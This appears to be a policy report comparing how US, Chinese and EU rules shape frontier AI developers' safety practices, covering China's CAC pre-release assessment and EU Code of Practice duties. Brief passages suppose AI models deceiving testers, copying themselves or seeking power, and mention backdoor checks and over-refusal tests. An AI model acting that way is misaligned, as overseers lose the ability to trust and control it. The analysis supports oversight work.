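# How political regime type shapes the safety practices of frontier AI developers

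## Regimes, developers and safety practices: what is being compared

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models, and most of them are based in the United States or China. American companies work under an elected government, courts that can overrule it and a press that can criticise both, while Chinese companies work under a Communist Party that no election can remove. Researchers and officials disagree about whether this difference affects how carefully companies handle the dangers of their models, and in which direction. People who argue about export controls and treaties often take an answer for granted.

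The risks considered here are mainly catastrophic ones, meaning mass harm from AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attacks, or from AI systems that people can no longer control.

### Regime type

Regime type means how rulers gain power and what limits them once they have it. A widely used measure comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts score countries on hundreds of questions, and V-Dem combines the scores into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, suffrage and the freedoms of speech and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the rule of law and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive. From these scores V-Dem sorts countries into four classes:

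- closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature
- electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair
- electoral democracies, where elections are free and fair and citizens have the freedoms that make voting meaningful
- liberal democracies, where courts and the legislature also constrain the executive and the law protects civil liberties

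China is a closed autocracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places it among the lowest-scoring countries in the world and describes the Gulf monarchies in similar terms. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has hereditary rulers and no political parties, which makes it a closed autocracy under the definition above. Every country in Western Europe counts as a democracy, so France is at least an electoral democracy, and it has long been classed as a liberal one.

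The United States complicates the comparison. The 2026 edition classifies it as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in over 50 years. Its liberal score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, and its electoral score from 0.84 to 0.74. Most of the fall came from weaker media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive to account, along with some loss of judicial independence. The scores for the quality of elections did not change. If democracy makes AI developers more careful, it presumably does so through the press, the legislature and the courts, and those are the areas where the US scores fell.

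Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, in a commentary printed with the report, call the cut-offs between regime classes arbitrary because the underlying scores are continuous. Two countries in different classes can be quite alike. Anyone comparing AI developers will learn more from whether a country's courts can overrule a ministry, or whether its newspapers can print a leak, than from its class.

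### Developers and their safety practices

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. "Near" has no natural boundary, so lawmakers have had to pick one. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes this figure as a reported middle ground between demands for 10^24 and 10^26. By a looser standard, frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax in China. Mistral in France and the government-backed institutes of Abu Dhabi are borderline cases.

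Safety practice means what a developer does to find, reduce and disclose the dangers of its models, not what it promises. The six most important practices roughly follow the stages of a model's life cycle.

Before release, a developer can run dangerous-capability tests that measure, for example, how much a model helps a novice with the steps towards a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network unaided. The developer can publish a safety framework, a policy that sets in advance which test results call for which safeguards and which should delay a release. It can also allow outside testing by a government institute or an independent firm, so that others don't have to rely on the developer's own results.

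The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. It may withhold the model, give it to selected users, sell access through a service it can monitor and shut off, or publish the model's parameters as open weights, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. After release, authorities or other developers learn from incident reports what has gone wrong. Whistleblower channels let employees report dangers to the board, a regulator or the public without losing their jobs.

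These practices are hard to compare across countries because "safety" can mean different things. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, reports that contacts close to China's regulators understand "safety" as security and control of information. Misuse for biological or chemical attack gets comparatively little attention, and loss of control over AI is largely absent from the companies' priorities. The checks that a Chinese service must pass before it opens to the public also deal heavily with political content. Counting safety staff or tests in the two countries could therefore mean comparing two different activities.

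Developers also differ in how much outsiders can see. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose anything because its shares do not trade on an exchange. It never announced its first outside fundraising. Rare public evidence of its valuation came from a luggage maker that had invested in a fund that bought a small stake, and had to tell its own shareholders. When a company this private publishes no results from dangerous-capability tests, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran no tests or withheld the results.

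### Ownership

Who owns and manages an operator is separate from who governs the country. Democracies and autocracies both have state and private operators, though not all four of these combinations exist in AI.

| | Private operator | State-run operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | Anthropic | Hanford, the US government's plutonium site in Washington State |
| **Autocracy** | Alibaba | Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals |

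Arguments about regimes and safety often compare cases that differ in both regime and ownership. If a Soviet plant did worse than a private American one, the cause could be censorship, or it could be that the same state ran the plant and inspected it. Comparing Hanford with Mayak comes closer to isolating the effect of regime because both were government-owned, although contractors ran Hanford. Nearly all frontier AI developers are private, while much of the best historical evidence on secrecy and accidents comes from state-run plants.

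DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that became famous in early 2025 for its cheap open-weight models, looks at first like an exception, and Graylin and colleagues call it "partially state-owned". But the largest backer of its first outside investment round was its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in about 20 billion yuan, according to the South China Morning Post. An earlier report by Fortune (2026), published in May 2026, that the round was led by the Big Fund, the state vehicle that finances China's chipmakers, proved wrong.

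The state bought a small stake in DeepSeek. After a filing of 17 November 2026, the National AI Industry Investment Fund held 0.39% of the company, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). Liang held 25.6% directly, and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held 49.7%. The remaining 24.3% belonged to two partnerships that pool investors' money. Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages both pools, according to 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026). The technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates Liang's combined direct and indirect holdings at about 67%.

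More state money came in through the pools. State-backed investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and Citic Securities, supplied about 27% of the money raised in the second round, according to figures from The Information relayed in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The round raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 615 billion, so these investors bought somewhat less than 5% of DeepSeek.

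Investors in the pools also have no voting rights in either round, according to 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. One state investor whose own rules prohibited such a structure stayed out of the second round, and investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate, according to 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. The AI fund, by contrast, invested directly in the first round and kept its voting rights, The Decoder (2026) reported.

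DeepSeek therefore counts as privately owned, at least on paper. A small stake can carry special rights in China. In 2021, for example, a state-linked entity took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and received a board seat. The reported terms for DeepSeek mention no such seat. But Chinese officials do not need shares to influence a developer. They can summon its managers or delay a release whether the state owns half the company or none of it, and they could do the same to Alibaba. Because this power comes from the regime, it would be a mistake to count it as ownership.

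Governments also hold small stakes in AI developers based in democracies. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, has invested in Mistral, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI. State ownership may still increase in China. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments there are seeking equity in AI start-ups, but that companies with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can be a liability in foreign markets.

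### Three rival claims

One view holds that democracies are safer because they expose errors and punish those responsible. Its best-known form is the economist Amartya Sen's observation, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press reports hunger early, and a government that must face voters has a reason to act on the reports. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions while the government continued the policies behind it, partly because local officials had misled their superiors with inflated harvest figures. Applied to AI, the argument is that journalists, courts and legislators expose and punish careless developers, and that developers take more care because they expect this.

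The mechanism works best on harm that people can see. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze pointed out that India has avoided famine since independence but tolerated everyday deprivation, whose toll over the decades exceeded that of the Chinese famine. This deprivation did not cause the same scandal. A catastrophic risk from AI is even harder to expose, because there may be no visible harm to report until the catastrophe happens.

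Others argue that autocracies are safer because they can impose restraint. The philosopher Hans Jonas took this possibility seriously in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He reasoned that modern technology endangers future generations, who cannot vote, and that a government that need not win elections can order sacrifices voters would refuse. But he doubted that the communist governments of his day would use this power wisely, given their own faith in technology. Applied to AI, the argument is that the Chinese government could halt a dangerous release by order, without delays from lawsuits or lobbying.

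The Chinese state plainly has the power to restrain AI developers, but it is much less clear whether officials have reason to use it against catastrophic risk. According to Graylin and colleagues, China's regional leaders answer for jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation and social stability. Only social stability gives them a reason to hold AI back, and it is mainly a reason to control political content. Chun and colleagues add that Chinese regulation is less centralised than it looks, with companies, academics and mid-level officials all shaping the rules. Filgueiras's study of 30 developing countries found that authoritarian governments got better results in developing AI, but this doesn't show that they would be good at restraining it.

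A third view is that regime type matters little compared with competition and company culture. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much caution to take, caution slows it down, and the winner's level of caution determines the chance of disaster. In the model, which does not include the form of government, the danger can rise when more teams join or when teams can see each other's progress. This view also emphasises culture because companies under the same laws behave differently. For example, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic partly because they wanted to make safety more central to the work. However, governments help set the pace of the race through subsidies, chip controls and military contracts, so competition may be one of the ways politics affects developers.

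These claims conflict less than their proponents tend to think. Exposure could improve incident reporting while central command makes it easier to stop a release. If so, the effect of regime type would differ by practice.

### Why inference is hard

There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and nearly all of those under autocracies are in China. Anything that Chinese developers have in common could therefore come from autocracy or from some other feature of China. The UAE is also an autocracy, but it does little to separate these explanations because its main developers depend on the government, so comparing them with other developers also introduces a difference in ownership.

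Several other differences run alongside the difference in regime.

The most obvious confounder is compute, the supply of advanced chips. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on foreign hardware outside China. Several argued that companies short of compute are more likely to cut corners on safety. This is plausible because safety tests use the same scarce chips as training, but it needs independent support because the people arguing it want the United States to lift its restrictions on chip sales to China. The United States imposes those restrictions partly because it sees China as a rival with a hostile system of government, so some of the shortage is a consequence of regime type. An analyst who adjusts for compute may therefore remove part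 of the effect under study.

A developer's distance from the frontier also affects its safety practices. A company that trails the leaders can see which dangers appear in their models before its own become as capable. It therefore has less reason to test early, and limited testing might reflect its technical position more than its government.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has fewer safety practices available, because it cannot monitor users, ban accounts or withdraw the model, and users can train the safeguards away. Chinese companies have favoured open weights. Their leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and described Alibaba's more closed approach to some of its models as a business decision. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering limits on overseas access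 to the most advanced models, so the choice may not remain purely commercial.

A young company may lack a testing team or a whistleblower policy simply because it has not set one up yet. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, while OpenAI was founded in 2015 and DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010.

No statistical adjustment can separate these factors with so few cases. Comparisons within one country help somewhat, because two American developers share a regime, so regime type cannot explain a large gap between their safety practices. The fall in the American score also allows a rough test over time. If courts, Congress and the press had been keeping developers careful, safety practices should slip as those institutions weaken. The test is noisy because the models became far more capable over the same period. It is more informative to trace a single mechanism from the state to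 the developer and check each step, such as whether a rule covers catastrophic risk at all, or whether an official who can stop a release has ever done so.

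## What a Chinese developer must do before releasing a model

Before a Chinese company opens a chatbot to the public, it must test the model against a list of 31 risks. It must then report the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and obtain a registration number. The CAC enforces this detailed procedure, but the list has no entry for any catastrophic risk.

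The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a regulation that the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides an English text.

### Who has to go through the procedure

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They cover apps, websites and programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software call a model. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

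Article 4 contains five duties. The first is to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of virtues such as patriotism and harmony that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012. This duty includes a ban on content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as on terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. The other four concern discrimination, commercial rights, personal rights, and the transparency and accuracy of the service.

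Article 17 also requires a security assessment and registration for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define the phrase, and the CAC reads it broadly enough to cover small websites that resell access to other companies' models. A service's possible influence on the public therefore triggers the assessment, rather than training compute as in the EU's AI Act. A modest public chatbot needs an assessment, but a far more capable model does not if only the company's own engineers use it.

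### The tests and their pass marks

Article 17 gives no method for assessing a general-purpose chatbot that a company has trained. The standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260) supplied one in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually called TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and appears in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

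The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But the introduction to the standard links it to registration, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. The developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax are among the organisations that drafted it.

The company starts with its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a data vendor, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means containing one of the first 29 risks on the list, the company must not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection and then filters the remaining data.

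To test the model, the company writes three banks of questions. One has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky answers and covers all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the last has at least 500 that it should answer. The company must update all three banks at least monthly. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, for filtering data and checking answers.

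| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | at least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | at least 98% clean |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean |
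| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

The 2024 document has the same percentages but a slightly different sampling method. The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes bad answers. It is lower than the thresholds for data, perhaps because a finished service can catch some of the remaining 10% before it reaches the user.

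### How a model can fail by refusing too much

Suppose the company's reviewers count 940 clean answers to 1,000 risky questions, and its software counts 930 in a separate sample. Both results exceed the minimum of 900. The model also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285.

The testers then draw 300 questions from a bank of questions that the model should answer. The standard requires the bank to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. The testers might ask how the National People's Congress passes a law, or what a famous revolutionary did. The model refuses 24 of the 300 questions, or 8%, and fails because the maximum is 15. Passing the content test doesn't make up for this, because the standard treats a model's output as compliant only if every result meets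 its threshold.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model to answer more political questions, but each extra answer could contain a prohibited statement. Retraining may also lead the model to answer questions it should refuse, and it can answer only six more of those before its refusals drop below 285. The developer has to find a setting that passes both tests, and a model that refuses all political questions would not.

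Chance can affect the result when samples are this small. A model that wrongly refuses 4% of harmless questions overall would still refuse more than 15 in about one in seven samples of 300 questions.

Neither document obliges the CAC to reject a model that misses a mark. TC260-003 let a company report that it did not meet a provision if it explained why and either showed that another measure worked as well or set out a plan to comply. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark in its main text but moves the two refusal marks to an appendix "for reference". Officials therefore have discretion to approve a model that misses a mark or reject one that meets them all.

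Companies write their own test questions, so the political limits on a model depend partly on their guesses about what officials will accept. China Media Project, a research group, examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped to write. The samples treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a possible threat to national unity.

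The group also asked three Chinese models, in English, whether they could recommend any exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied with stock statements about the government's care for ethnic cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and praised official efforts. One question provides little evidence of how often these models evade political questions in general, but the replies point to a gap in the test. The standard doesn't define a refusal, so a polite reply with no information might count as an answer.

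### What the 31 risks cover

The list has five groups, which follow the five duties in Article 4 of the Interim Measures.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
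| Rights of other people | 7 | privacy, defamation, physical and mental health | 20 |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | gross errors, useless answers | 20 |

By this count, 8 risks fall under politics, 16 under rights (9 on discrimination and 7 on other personal rights), 5 under commerce and 2 under reliability. The political entries on subversion, national security and image, and separatism protect the state directly. The other five cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. Many democracies also restrict some of this content, so it would be wrong to call the whole assessment censorship.

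None of the 31 entries mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. A question about making a nerve agent would probably fit under terrorism or the catch-all for illegal content. A careful developer could add many such questions to its bank, but the standard does not require any.

A paragraph in the 2024 document's general provisions told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It did not include a test or pass mark for these risks. The 2025 standard omits the paragraph, although China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Frameworks discuss such dangers.

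Something similar happened to a set of safety tests run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that the first version of the tests, in April 2024, covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods. These two cases don't establish a trend, but they suggest that concern about extreme risks was easier to include in a first draft than to keep in a working test.

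Adding weapons questions to the existing test would not be enough, because models pass or fail on their average score. If 50 of a bank's 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could give dangerous answers to all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were safe. An average is reasonable for insults or copyright violations, where each failure does limited harm, but a single complete and correct set of weapon instructions could do serious harm.

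### Which skills carry over

Some of the work would still help a developer that decided to take catastrophic risk seriously. Writing thousands of questions meant to provoke bad answers, and renewing them every month, is a form of red-teaming, or attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. A team that can get a model to praise separatism could use some of the same methods to try to make it give dangerous information about a pathogen, though it would need biologists to judge the answers.

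The classifiers that remove prohibited political content from training data could also remove detailed virology if developers trained them to recognise it. Developers would already have the software, the staff and the habit of checking their sources.

Monitoring is probably the most useful requirement. The standard requires developers to monitor what users type, watch for attempts to manipulate the model, and suspend people who repeatedly enter prohibited material. A developer could use the same systems to spot someone assembling a cyberattack. The standard also calls for regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and a new assessment after every important update.

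Some evidence suggests that companies already do this. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report on a CAC enforcement campaign, MiniMax detected and blocked users trying to write viruses and phishing software. Zhipu built a system to catch users who disguise their intentions over several turns of conversation, and DeepSeek added software that looks for malicious samples in its training data. The report comes from the CAC's own website and includes no figures on how well these measures work.

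Other parts of the assessment, such as political keyword lists, copyright checks and questions about heroic martyrs, won't help find dangerous capabilities. The refusal tests are a partial exception, because a biology filter also has to separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

The larger gap is that neither Chinese document includes a dangerous-capability test, which measures what a model can do. Every test of the model checks only its replies to questions. A model can refuse every improper question in the bank and still be able to break into a network, and a user who gets past the refusals can then use that ability.

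### Registration and labels

After finishing its assessment, the company applies to the CAC through the regulator's local office. Under TC260-003, the company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it did its own, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance had to sign the report. One person could sign in two of these roles. If officials later find that the tests were poor, they can see who signed off on the results.

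The Interim Measures don't explicitly require developers to register a model before launch, but in practice they must. China Media Project describes registration as a condition for launching any model legally in China. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 registered services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Foreign companies also register. Apple completed registration for its AI features on tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

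A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a lighter local procedure. The CAC counted 955 such apps by the end of October. Each app must display the name of its underlying model and the relevant registration number, so that users and officials can trace a bad answer to its developer.

The state learns much more from this process than the public does. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires developers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. The public register identifies the service and its operator but doesn't include test results, so an outside researcher can find out that a model passed, but not whether it scored 91% or 99%, or which questions it failed.

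The company must also label what its model produces. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that detailed rules and a mandatory technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025. One label must be visible to the user. Another, hidden in the file's metadata, identifies the company that generated the content. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the visible label to remain when a user downloads or copies the file.

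App stores help enforce the labelling rules. Before listing an app, they must ask the developer whether it offers generative AI and check its labelling documents, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Huawei's store has since added a special review of registration and labels, Xinhua reports. Labels help people recognise fakes and help the police trace them, but they have little effect on whether a model can help with an attack.

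### Duties after launch

Once the service is open, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the company to stop generating any illegal content it discovers, remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter to the authorities. If the company finds a user engaged in illegal activity, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report that as well. Article 15 requires a channel for public complaints.

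TC260-003 required companies to suspend a user after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company choose its own number, as long as it tells users the rule. The company also needs enough staff to monitor a service of its size, and their duties include keeping up with national policy.

Article 14 works as a kind of incident reporting rule, but it covers only illegal content and illegal use. It would clearly apply to a user caught planning a chemical attack. The Interim Measures don't require a developer to tell anyone if it discovers in its own laboratory that a model has deceived its testers or tried to copy itself to another server, because neither case involves illegal content or a criminal user.

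### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Interim Measures leave most penalties to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Wang (2026) notes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that an amendment in force since 1 January 2026 raised the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law.

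Much of the enforcement comes in campaigns. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC said it had dealt with about 3,500 AI products. A new campaign began in April 2026, and its first targets included unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and 26,000 accounts, and had removed nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua. The totals don't count unregistered models separately, so they don't show how many companies had skipped the assessment.

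Individual cases show more clearly who gets punished and how severely. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), published that September, describes ten recent cases, two of which involve generative AI services. A company in Sichuan offered chat and image generation through a small program inside WeChat, the messaging app. It had added no labels and carried out no security assessment, and the authorities ordered it to take the program offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that resold access to several large models, also without an assessment. The authorities warned it and ordered it to correct the problem and deal strictly with the people responsible.

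Neither company paid a fine, while six of the eight cases about hacking, data leaks and personal information led to fines. Both AI cases concerned small operators, and the stated danger in both was "content security". The CAC picks such cases as examples for other companies, so they may not be typical. They confirm that officials check for missing assessments and will close a service over one, but they give no evidence that officials have ever punished a developer for failing to look for a dangerous capability.

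Public penalties may understate the pressure on large developers. A company that needs the CAC's cooperation for every new product has strong reasons to fix a problem when the agency calls, and such calls leave no public record.

### The 2026 rules on AI companions

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Regulators had published a draft in December 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026. This is the best evidence so far that Chinese regulators can act quickly on a harm that is not mainly political.

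The central prohibition concerns a pattern of behaviour, as Roeingh (2026) points out in *Love, Simulated*, a comparison of Chinese and European law. Companies may not let an AI companion pander excessively to users or encourage emotional dependence, even if no single message contains anything illegal. They may not offer virtual partners to minors. The service must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user is in danger of suicide, the company must step in and contact a guardian or an emergency contact.

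A companion service also needs its own security assessment when it launches, when its technology changes significantly, or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers eight areas, including training data and the protection of minors and the elderly.

The fines are small, normally 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and up to 200,000 yuan (about €26,000) if a violation causes actual harm to life or health. Even so, Tencent closed the companion feature in its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and Alibaba ended its own on the day the rules took effect. ByteDance gave users of Doubao, an app with roughly 345 million monthly users, three months to move their characters to another of its apps before it deleted them. Roeingh treats the shutdowns as proof that China enforced the rules, although in that account the companies withdrew the features themselves. They may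 have done so because "sustained emotional interaction" is a vague term, and closing a feature in a general-purpose assistant was safer than guessing what the term covered.

The final text also demanded less of companies than the draft. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that the draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency, such as when a user is suicidal. The final version requires companies only to take "necessary intervention measures" and message the user's contacts. Protections for children became stricter over the same period, but age checks remain weak. Roeingh found that ByteDance reserves the right to verify the ages of its companion app's users but does not do so by default.

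The same legal technique could apply to catastrophic risk. A regulation that prohibits a system from making users dependent on it could also prohibit it from deceiving its operators, and require an assessment of that risk. Officials seem to lack the motive to write such a rule. With companion apps, they could already see the harm. The apps had millions of young users, parents were worried, and observers linked the rules to the government's concern about falling birth rates.

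### Models that never enter the procedure

The Interim Measures regulate services, and this leaves several routes around them.

A developer can release a model by publishing its weights, but the rules don't mention this in either their article on scope or their definition of a provider. A developer that uploads its weights to a download site and runs no service for the mainland public has a good argument that it needs no assessment, though the text doesn't settle the question. Most large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also offer a chatbot or an API in mainland China and have to register that service.

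Monitoring, suspensions and reports to the authorities are the parts of the procedure that would help most against catastrophic misuse, but they don't apply to downloaded copies of a model. Those copies can still retain the model's political training. Wang cites a chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, that repeated Beijing's preferred views about China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

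The CAICT report, which has co-authors from the industry and public security ministries, warns that open-source tools make misuse easier. Its example is KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool that users could download from the code-sharing site GitHub and set up in under five minutes. ChinAI adds that an outside analysis found the tool technically unimpressive. The removal of nine datasets in the 2026 campaign shows that the CAC will sometimes act against open-source material, but no rule yet requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities before publishing weights.

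The Interim Measures cover only services to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a developer that serves only customers abroad. They also exempt research and internal use, so a company could let its most capable model write code, run experiments and operate its computer systems for months before any assessment began. This is a serious omission for anyone worried about loss of control, since a model with wide access inside a company could do damage without ever being released.

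In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies finalised separate rules that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees and have them review AI projects before work begins. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase, according to AI Safety in China. Whether reviewers will look for catastrophic risks depends on supporting standards for risk assessment, which two government institutes had announced but not yet written when the rules came out.

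## What European and American law requires of frontier developers

European and American laws on frontier AI cover the dangers that China's pre-release assessment leaves out, namely weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They require the largest developers to look for these dangers, write down how they will handle them, and tell regulators or the public what they find. But they set almost no safety thresholds that a model must meet, so each developer decides for itself how much danger is too much.

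The EU has one binding law for all its member states. The US federal government has no equivalent, so the American rules come from the states, mainly California and New York.

### The EU's four duties

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those classed as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model above the 10^25-operation threshold, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models. The duties are the same for any developer that puts such a model on the European market, whether Chinese or American, and publishing the weights does not remove them.

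A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against hackers and physical intrusion. These duties have applied since August 2025, although the EU has postponed other parts of the Act.

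Article 55 gives little detail on how to carry this out. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Regulators presume that a company following the Code complies.

### How the Code of Practice works

The Code's chapter on safety and security, which anyone can read in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, turns the four duties into a procedure:

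1. The developer identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.
2. For each of these risks, it defines tiers of capability that it can measure, including at least one that the model has not reached.
3. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
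4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The result of a risk assessment depends largely on how the developer defines its risk tiers. For biological weapons, a developer might set its lowest tier at a model that gives no more help than a textbook, a higher tier at one that speeds up a trained biologist's work, and the highest at one that can guide a novice through the whole process. Another developer could define the tiers differently. The Code requires each company to justify its choices and to estimate when its models will reach the next tier.

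The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sees most of this work. A developer must send the office its full safety framework within five business days of approving it. By the time the model goes on sale, the developer must also send a Model Report with all the relevant test results, its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

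After release, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The security rules also contain one of the chapter's few concrete benchmarks. A developer must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack, as well as for insiders and any other attackers it expects. It can stop protecting a model's weights once it has published them.

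Incident deadlines depend on the harm, and run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

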